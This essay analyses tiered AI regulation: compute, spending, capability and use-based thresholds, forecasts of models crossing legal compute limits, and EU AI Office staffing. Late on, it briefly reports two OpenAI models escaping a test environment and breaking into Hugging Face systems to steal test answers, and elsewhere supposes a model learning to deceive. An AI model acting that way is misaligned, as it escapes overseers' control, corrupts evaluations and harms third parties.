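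The cases do support the narrower conclusion that filings nobody has to read take little of an agency's time but usually achieve little. For example, Guha and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped testing random samples of food, and that federal auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health also oversee a register of clinical trials. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials had avoided imposing penalties.

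Mandatory disclosure can sometimes improve a company's conduct before anyone reads the filing. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that hedge funds changed their internal governance and misreported less after disclosure became mandatory, even without enforcement by the regulator. Having to describe its safety tests might likewise make an AI developer notice that it hasn't run any. But hedge funds have sophisticated investors who study the disclosures and can withdraw their money. Guha and colleagues also cite a study of accounting rules, which found that the benefits of disclosure were concentrated in countries that strengthened enforcement at the same time.

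## Whether a threshold can pick out the most dangerous systems

If an agency stores low-risk filings without reading them, exempting the firms that send them saves little time. A tiered law can still help staff decide whom to examine, but only if most of the dangerous systems end up in the top tier and assigning systems to tiers doesn't take too many hours.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. A threshold flags 50 systems for the top tier, and 15 of those are dangerous. Of the flagged systems, 30% are dangerous (15 ÷ 50), and the other 35 are false alarms. The threshold catches 75% of the dangerous systems (15 ÷ 20) and misses five, which stay in the lower tier.

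This is much better than chance, since 50 systems picked at random would include just one dangerous system on average. But examiners would still spend 70% of their time on harmless systems and miss a quarter of the dangerous ones.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The table assumes that a full examination takes 400 staff hours.

| Threshold | Systems flagged | Dangerous systems caught | Share of flagged systems that are dangerous | Missed systems | Staff hours |
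|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 9 | 45% | 11 | 8,000 |
| Middle | 50 | 15 | 30% | 5 | 20,000 |
| Low | 150 | 18 | 12% | 2 | 60,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes 12,000 more hours and catches six more dangerous systems, or 2,000 hours per system. Lowering it again, from middle to low, takes another 40,000 hours and catches only three more, or over 13,000 hours per system.

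At $100 an hour, each of those last three systems costs about $1.3 million to find. That is cheap if even one such system in a hundred would otherwise do $1 billion in damage, the level California treats as catastrophic. But an agency that can't hire has to take the hours from its existing staff, and the low threshold would use 60,000 of the imaginary agency's 64,000 hours.

In reality nobody has a list of the 20 dangerous systems, so legislators can't fill in this table before they choose. Even long-established tiers make both mistakes. American regulators, for example, have sent some high-risk medical devices through the lighter of their two main reviews. For AI, laws and proposals rely on five main triggers:

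| Trigger | What staff must find out | When they can know it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training took | Before training | Misses models that achieve a lot with little compute |
| Revenue or spending | The developer's accounts | Every year | Misses developers that build something dangerous cheaply |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | During or after training | Comes late, and misses whatever the tests don't cover |
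| Area of use | What customers do with the system | Usually after release | Flags many harmless tools |
| Designation by the agency | Whatever the agency thinks relevant | Whenever staff look | Misses systems that staff don't know about |

### The case for training compute

A developer can work out training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, a developer would need about 20,000 of these chips for six months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A company knows well in advance that it is planning such a project, but it can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

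Compute also costs money, so most small firms fall below the threshold. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark guessed that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies, including some in Europe, had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the EU's lower threshold to cover far more firms than its drafters had planned.

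Evasion is also less of a problem with compute thresholds than with most others. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. Staying below the threshold therefore usually makes the model less dangerous too. This argument assumes that methods stay the same, but they have changed a great deal since legislators first chose these figures.

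### How small models become capable

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and reward to reason through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

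Models like these do better with more inference compute, the computing power used to answer a question, and a user can increase it without further training. According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would fall below the EU threshold by a factor of ten. Ansari also finds that none of the main threshold regimes attaches any duty to inference.

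A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The small model gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training, but the compute used for that training may not count toward the small model's total. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, adds that cleaner training data and better model designs can raise capability with no extra compute. Its example is the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model, which scores below a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion. The example is weaker than it looks, because parameter count measures a model's size, not its training compute. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough data.

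Even supporters of compute thresholds disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. But they cite estimates that such later improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. The EU AI Act's preamble therefore suggests including fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that later training had grown to perhaps 10–20% of total training compute by 2025, so the choice now matters more.

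Compute thresholds will probably become harder to apply. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, legislators would have to decide whether the successor belongs in the same tier. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be in the top tier in only one of them.

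The figures are also hard to check. Cloud providers could confirm them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators still relied on developers' own figures and that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

### Recent models and the legal thresholds

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index, and estimates training compute where it can. Its data show strong models on the wrong side of both legal thresholds:

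| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability index | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

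Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scores far above GPT-4 but falls below the EU compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which Epoch estimates took over 80 times as much compute to train.

Epoch marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the index scores are uncertain by several points. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4 is more reliable, because Epoch considers both compute figures likely and the gap in scores is large. Epoch gives no compute figure for most of the newest models, so outsiders can't easily check which of them are above the threshold.

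DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimated the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which are harder to train for.

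The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure of six to seven months as of October 2026.

A high score on general tests doesn't make a model dangerous, but some open-weight models can clearly do harm. Epoch reported in October 2026 that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An earlier model in the series, GLM-4.7, was trained with less than half the compute set by the EU threshold.

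The EU threshold is also starting to cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028.

France and Germany want a higher threshold, partly to protect their own firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but by April had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't cover Kimi K2.5. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover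 Kimi K2.5 and many weaker models, but would still miss DeepSeek-V3.2.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Ball had predicted this dilemma in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Banking law can use size as a trigger because banks generally want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that developers try to cut even without a legal reason to do so. If legislators keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below it, but if the threshold stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry.

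Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 reply to critics, defends a compute threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to test, much as Heim and Koessler do. It argues that without one, someone would have to test every new model, which would waste resources and ruin many start-ups.

The 1,000-system example supports this reply. Giving every system a short, 20-hour test would take 20,000 hours, as many as all the full examinations under the middle threshold. Suppose staff test only the 150 systems above the low threshold, which takes 3,000 hours, and flag 40 of them, including 17 of the 18 dangerous ones. Fully examining those 40 takes another 16,000 hours. The agency then catches 17 dangerous systems in 19,000 hours, compared with 15 in 20,000 hours under the middle threshold alone. This result depends on a short test that rarely misses a dangerous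 system, and such a test may not exist for some risks.

If a compute threshold is treated only as a first filter, its critics and defenders are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, whose work Cohere's paper draws on, questioned in 2024 whether compute was a good proxy for risk at all. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role of thresholds. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also defend a threshold as a filter, provided that someone keeps it up to date. Ansari, who emphasizes how much thresholds leave out, still considers them a useful first screen.

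It is still disputed whether a compute threshold misses too many dangerous models. Transformer expects new dangers to appear first in the models with the most compute. The open-weight data give this some support, since models trained with little compute tend to trail the frontier by months. A threshold could then give an agency early warning of a danger, even if it missed later low-compute models that posed the same danger. But if Epoch's estimates are right, GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and a threshold of 10^26 would have flagged only Grok 4.

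Transformer suggests adding inference compute to the total, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. Both changes would give up some of compute's advantages as a filter. Users decide how much inference compute a model uses, so nobody knows the amount before release. An agency can't tell which models are equally capable without testing them, and the filter was supposed to save it that work.

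### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to check because firms already report it for tax. It indicates which developers can afford to comply with demanding rules, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their systems are. A laboratory may earn nothing from its most capable model if it uses the model only for its own research, and a company may have huge sales of an old chatbot without building anything new.

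Spending on AI research is a better guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for an entity-based trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research that counts is work to train models on broad data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving them general abilities comparable to human cognition.

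If the top tier is defined by how much a developer spends, the agency can examine anything a developer in that tier builds. The law would cover o1-mini because its maker spends enough, regardless of how much compute the model took to train. The law could also address risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or it might own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly capable agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has that knowledge.

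A law that requires a report for each new model has to define when a modified model becomes a new one, and the agency has to apply that definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would also avoid this work, because developers would instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they had found, with an extra report before any major decision.

Someone would still have to decide which spending counts. The same engineers may work on a frontier model and a search engine, and the same data centre can serve both. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the option of counting only spending on compute. That would be simpler to audit, but it would bring back some of the arguments about what the compute was for. Planned spending is even harder to check, because a company can change its plans.

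A bigger gap is that a developer can reach a dangerous capability without spending $1 billion, particularly if it starts from an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest legislators could add a second entity-based tier if only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier had such a capability, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long.

Legislators can combine the triggers, as California's proposed SB 27 does by requiring both high spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP. Requiring both reduces false alarms but misses any developer that fails either test. A law that covered developers meeting at least one test would miss fewer but would require more examinations.

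### Tested capability

The most direct approach is to put a model in the top tier when tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments are increasingly able to run such tests. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, even before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

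But the agency has to do the expensive testing before it knows whether a model belongs in the tier. Heim and Koessler reject tested capability as a first filter for this reason, and because a first filter should work early in development. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to test for them.

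They also warn that companies may avoid testing their models if a bad result brings heavy duties. Legislators could make testing compulsory, but they would then need another trigger to decide which companies had to test. Tested capability therefore works best for deciding what safeguards a model needs, after a cruder filter has determined who must test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at most cautiously accept tested capability as a trigger for models that clearly show a highly dangerous capability.

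### Area of use

The EU AI Act's "high-risk" tier depends mainly on what a system does. This makes sense for hiring tools and exam marking, where the harm comes from the decision and a small model can do as much damage as a large one. The tier is a poor way to find frontier risks, because if a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that later uses it will have little chance of noticing.

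Sorting systems by use also takes a lot of time. In 2023 the German organization appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. If the same share of the 1,000 imaginary systems were unclear and each took ten hours to settle, settling them would take 4,000 hours, as long as ten full examinations. Firms would do much of this work, because the Act has them classify their own systems first, but the agency would still have to answer their questions and check at least some of their classifications.

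The EU's final Act changed the rules for this tier by exempting any system in a listed area that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems in these areas that profile people are always high-risk. The exemption should remove some false alarms, but firms and officials must now also judge which systems qualify for it. The Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

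The 2026 amendment postpones the high-risk rules, which mainly gives firms with unclear systems more time to find out whether those rules apply to them. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment's other main changes are two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The appliedAI figure is therefore out of date for the present law, but nobody appears to have recalculated it for the final text.

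The Commission reduced the work of sorting general-purpose models by using numerical thresholds. Its July 2025 guidelines treat training compute of 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Applying a fixed threshold takes less staff time than judging each case, but a firm can greatly change a model's behaviour with a small amount of fine-tuning and stay below the threshold.

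### Designation by the agency

A legislature can also let the agency add individual systems to the top tier. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may add a general-purpose model that falls below the compute threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above it. It can consider test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. The Commission could in principle use this power on a model like Kimi K2.5.

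Designation could correct the mistakes of every other trigger, but only for systems that staff already know about and have time to assess. The firm may object, so the agency also needs evidence that would stand up in court. Clear criteria would make this easier, but in 2026 the Commission plans to set aside its work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

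Developers can use the same flexibility to get out of the tier. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. With that notice, the provider can argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. If 30 providers did this and each case took 100 hours, the office would spend 3,000 hours on models that might turn out to be harmless. Refusing to hear such arguments would save those hours, but staff would then have to supervise every harmless model that met the threshold for as long as it stayed in the tier.

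## How many staff the top tier would need

Even if a threshold classified every model correctly, it could put more models in the top tier than an agency has time to examine. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's staffing plans did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Whether they are right depends on how many models or developers the office must supervise and how much work each one takes. Forecasters have estimated the number of models in some detail, but the work per developer is much less certain.

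### Forecasting the number of models

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross the legal compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute that the world would use for AI. One analysis expected it to grow 3.4 times a year, while past training data suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which makes about 4.1 times a year.
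2. They split off the share that developers would use to train the models they release. They put this at 40% for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to other uses, such as experiments and running models for users.
3. They distributed the training compute across models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had used about 90% of it. Models between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest had used about 9%.

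For each size band, they then drew models at random until the models had used up the band's compute. They ran the whole calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and other uncertain quantities. The table gives the medians, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
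|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The numbers of models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP grow faster each year. But if the threshold moves with the size of the largest training run, the number of new models it covers stays at about 15 a year.

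A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the year's largest run uses 15% of all training compute, which is close to Kumar and Manning's central assumption, and the average model within a factor of ten of it is 40% as large. Those models together use 90% of training compute, so there are about 0.90 ÷ (0.15 × 0.40) = 15 of them. Total compute doesn't affect this count, because if it quadruples, the largest run and the threshold quadruple too.

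The result depends on how widely developers share the compute. The same formula would give 45 models if the largest run used only 5% of the compute, and four or five if it used half. A moving threshold therefore protects an agency from growth in computing power, but not from growth in the number of firms that can compete at the frontier.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every actual count. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Some medians were also far from the actual counts. In 2021, for example, developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but the method's median was nine.

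### Later counts

Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The count so far fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of between 32 and 64 such models by the end of 2025, but the newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list covers only the first few months of the forecast. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have listed estimates above 10^26 operations, and Epoch calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

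Epoch AI also published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, in May 2025. It starts with the largest training run, whose size depends on investment, chip prices and training time. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The forecast for the start of 2030 is over 200, though there might be only about 60 if investment stalled, or more than 500 if it boomed.

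The two forecasts agree fairly well, but this offers limited reassurance because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller and unpublished models. Epoch also counts a model and its later versions once if they share a main training run. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, as one model, though a regulator might well want to test both.

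Who made the models matters just as much to an agency. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

### Staff per model and per firm

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 staff. At 1,600 hours each, they work 64,000 hours a year, the same as the hypothetical agency in the earlier examples. The table divides those hours among several versions of the top tier.

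| What the unit would supervise | Number | Staff for each | Hours a year for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 0.24 | 390 |
| Only the models that cross 10^25 FLOP during 2028 | 48 | 0.83 | 1,330 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 | 2.7 | 4,270 |
| Developers at the frontier | 5 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 6,400 to 12,800 |

The figure of 0.24 is too low. The 165 models include every model that has ever crossed the threshold, such as GPT-4 from March 2023, even those that developers no longer offer. Kumar and Manning also point out that the EU won't regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as in China. Three of the 33 models on Epoch's list are video generators, which may not count as general-purpose models. However, a firm that modifies someone else's model may create a new one for the AI Office to supervise.

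The figure of 2.7 staff per model is probably too optimistic, because staff would have to keep supervising a model after the year ends. If each model stayed under supervision for two years, the unit would have about 30 at a time, with 1.3 staff for each.

Supervising firms looks easiest, and it does save some work, because staff who have learned how OpenAI approves a release don't have to learn it again for the next model. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten firms covers only American ones. A unit of 40 would have 3.3 staff for each of the 12 developers on Epoch's list, and fewer for casework, because some of the 40 must manage the unit or write guidance.

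Even so, the table shows how much it matters whether an agency supervises laboratories or individual models. The same 40 people could give each frontier laboratory a small permanent team, or each covered model about ten weeks of one person's time.

### What one developer takes

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Sending the same questions to ten firms takes little longer than sending them to one, but reading the answers and working out what each firm has left out takes about ten times as long.

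The office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can demand access to the source code and appoint experts from the panel to do the testing (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Getting access to frontier models can take months. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission promised a plan for "structured access", which might save staff from negotiating each case separately.

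Staff also need time to learn each laboratory's methods. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that each developer decides for itself what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Two laboratories could both report that a model had passed its biological risk tests and mean different things. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make it easier for staff to compare developers.

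Disputes can take far longer than tests. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond with evidence, under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex. The developer can then go to court. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that more than seven years passed between the Commission's decision in the Google Shopping competition case and the end of Google's appeal. A similar case that occupied five people from the safety unit would take up an eighth of the unit's staff.

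The office can avoid some of these disputes by settling. Christoph notes that a developer can offer to reduce a risk, and that the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Staff would still have to judge whether the offer was good enough and check that the developer kept to it.

Incidents are the hardest work to plan for. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A team of regulators in regular contact with OpenAI might have heard sooner, but its powers would have been unclear. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

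Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena reports. Placing four people in each of ten laboratories would take the whole safety unit, leaving nobody in Brussels to run tests or handle a court case.

### Comparisons with other supervisors

There appears to be no public data on how many staff hours a government institute spends testing one frontier model. The nearest evidence is that Britain's institute could not test every new model in early 2024.

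Suppose a full evaluation takes eight people six weeks, or roughly one staff-year. Testing 15 new frontier models a year would take 15 people, leaving the EU unit 25 for everything else. Testing the 48 models that may cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would take 48 people, more than the unit has. If an evaluation took three staff-years, testing even 15 models would take 45 people, also too many for the unit.

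US regulators continuously supervise nuclear power plants and the largest banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at a plant and sends specialists for particular inspections. The largest American banks have had dozens of government examiners working in their offices. Stationing two inspectors at each of ten AI laboratories would take 20 people, equal to half the staff of the EU's safety unit. Stationing thirty examiners at each would take 300, about twice the staff of the entire AI Office.

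Overseeing a laboratory probably takes more people than the two resident inspectors at a nuclear power plant. A reactor changes little from year to year, and inspectors can check it against detailed engineering standards. A laboratory may release several models a year, and much of what an examiner would check has no agreed standard yet. But a laboratory has fewer lines of business than a giant bank, so it may not need dozens of examiners. Ten examiners for each of five to ten laboratories would total 50 to 100, and the lead drafters of the EU's code of practice wanted 100.

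### Pour Demain's estimate

The policy organization Pour Demain recommends a higher number, at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That would allow 16 people for each of ten developers.

The EU's distance from this target depends on which staff are counted. The safety unit has 40 people, a quarter of the target. The safety and compliance units together have 71, or 44%. By this broader count the target looks achievable, since the roughly 40 posts that the Commission plans to add in 2027 would bring the total to about 70%.

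Some people give similar numbers for the whole AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggests that even 160 staff might be too few. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people to implement the Act. The office had about 85 staff at the time and more than 140 by the summer of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to more than triple, from 23 to 77, over the two years to the end of 2026.

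Outside experts can fill only a small part of the staffing gap. If each of the 60 members of the Commission's scientific panel worked ten days a year, they would add the equivalent of about three full-time staff. They might still be very useful for work that needs rare skills, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Limiting the top tier to a few firms doesn't guarantee that an agency will have enough staff to supervise them either. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies its main duties to only a handful of very large technology companies, yet Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission is 76% short of the staff it needs to supervise them. A few rich companies can occupy many officials by contesting every point.

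### Keeping the top tier small

If legislators set a fixed compute threshold at the frontier, it soon becomes outdated. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the training compute of the largest models has grown four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a threshold that matches the compute of today's largest model will, in about 18 months, be a tenth of what the largest model then uses. Many more developers can then afford to cross it.

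Raising the threshold helps for a while. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would cut the number of models above it from 77 to 24. By the end of 2028 the number would be back up to 81, so the tenfold increase would gain the AI Office about two years. Raising the threshold again at that point, to 10^27, would cut the number to 27.

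Each change requires someone to study which models would leave the tier and whether they are still dangerous. The Commission can amend the EU figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object.

The EU must also track models that the Commission has placed in the tier individually. Their developers can request reassessment after six months if they have new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. With 20 such models, staff could receive up to 40 requests a year.

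A moving threshold would avoid repeated amendments. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and covers any model trained that quarter with more than a tenth as much compute. This would keep the number of newly covered models near 15 a year, but the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest model took, which developers often keep secret.

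A moving threshold would also make planning harder. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A developer plans a run of 10^26 and expects to be covered. If a competitor then releases a model that took 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 in the next period. If the developer trains its model in that period, the model falls outside the tier, though it is just as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning accept that a moving threshold makes sense only if danger depends at least partly on a model's distance from the frontier.

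They see two ways to deal with a growing top tier. Governments can either hire more staff and give the less risky models in the tier lighter duties, or remove some models from the tier. Lighter duties would in effect create another tier inside the top one, and staff would have to decide which models belong in it.

More developers would also cross a spending threshold over time, though perhaps more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. If its research budget grew as fast, a developer that spends $120 million this year would pass a $1 billion threshold in two years. Legislators could raise the threshold each year in line with the industry's spending, which is easier to measure than the compute used to train a secret model.

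## Whether saved staff time reaches the frontier

Even a small top tier needs staff who can supervise it, and supporters of tiered regulation expect to free some of them from low-risk work. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* makes this argument about medical devices, warning that regulating a device more heavily than necessary can take staff away from high-risk or novel ones.

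Staff time saved on low-risk filings may not go to overseeing frontier models. The staff who handled those filings may be unable to evaluate a frontier model, legislators may cut the budget when the workload falls, or other duties may take up the time.

### Staff with different skills

In the original 64,000-hour example, any of the imaginary agency's 40 staff could do any job, so exempting low-risk developers raised the staff time for each of the 10 frontier developers from 2,400 hours to 6,000.

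Suppose instead that only 10 of the 40 staff can evaluate frontier models. They supply 16,000 hours, or 1,600 per frontier developer. The other 30 supply 48,000 hours, which is enough to review all the low-risk filings (40,000 hours). Exempting the firms that send those filings adds no hours for frontier review, because the experts don't review them anyway.

Tiers could even reduce the staff time spent on frontier developers. In the example, disputes about who belongs in the top tier take 4,000 hours, and many of them depend on technical questions. If only the experts can settle these disputes, each frontier developer gets 1,200 hours instead of 1,600. By the formula used earlier, the remaining harm rises from about 38% to 45% of its potential.

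General staff could do some of the frontier work, such as reading safety frameworks, following up incident reports or negotiating access to a model. The table shows how much difference this would make, assuming that general staff settle the disputes and spend all their spare time helping the experts.

| Value of a general staff hour, compared with an expert hour | Flat duty, every filing reviewed: expert-equivalent hours per frontier developer | Tiers: expert-equivalent hours per frontier developer |
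|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A quarter | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Half | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| The same | 2,400 | 6,000 |

If an hour of general staff time is worth a quarter of an expert hour, tiers reduce the remaining harm from about 36% to 27%, which is still a useful gain. But ten experts can direct only a limited number of assistants, and extra lawyers can't replace the one biologist who understands a test result.

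Tiers would also free expert time directly if the general staff could not handle all the low-risk work. Suppose each of the 5,000 low-risk developers attracts one complaint a year, and each complaint takes three hours. The low-risk work then takes 55,000 hours in total, which is 7,000 more than the general staff have. If the experts make up the difference, they have only 900 hours for each frontier developer. Exempting the low-risk developers raises that to 1,600. An agency could check its timesheets to see whether its experts are doing low-risk work before asking legislators for tiers.

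### Keeping the money and the time

Tiers reduce the imaginary agency's low-risk work by 36,000 hours, the work of about 22 people. The agency gains most if it can replace those general staff with experts. If an expert costs twice as much as a general employee, the pay for 22 general staff would hire 11 experts. They would add 17,600 hours, raising the time for each frontier developer from 1,600 hours to 3,360. This is probably the best version of the argument for tiers, but it requires legislators to keep the budget unchanged and the agency to find 11 experts.

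Suppose instead that legislators respond to the lighter workload by cutting 10 of the 40 jobs as people leave. Experts tend to have the best offers elsewhere, so perhaps four of the ten who leave are experts. The six experts who stay can then give each frontier developer 960 hours, 40% less than before the exemption.

The saved time can also go to other work, even without a cut. Ministers might ask the agency to advise schools on chatbots, or a scandal about deepfakes might keep half the office busy for months. The law that created the tiers would not mention either of these demands on staff.

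### American medical devices

American law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976, from tongue depressors in class I to pacemakers and replacement heart valves in class III. A new class III device generally needs full approval, which usually requires clinical data from the manufacturer. Most other devices that need review take a lighter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

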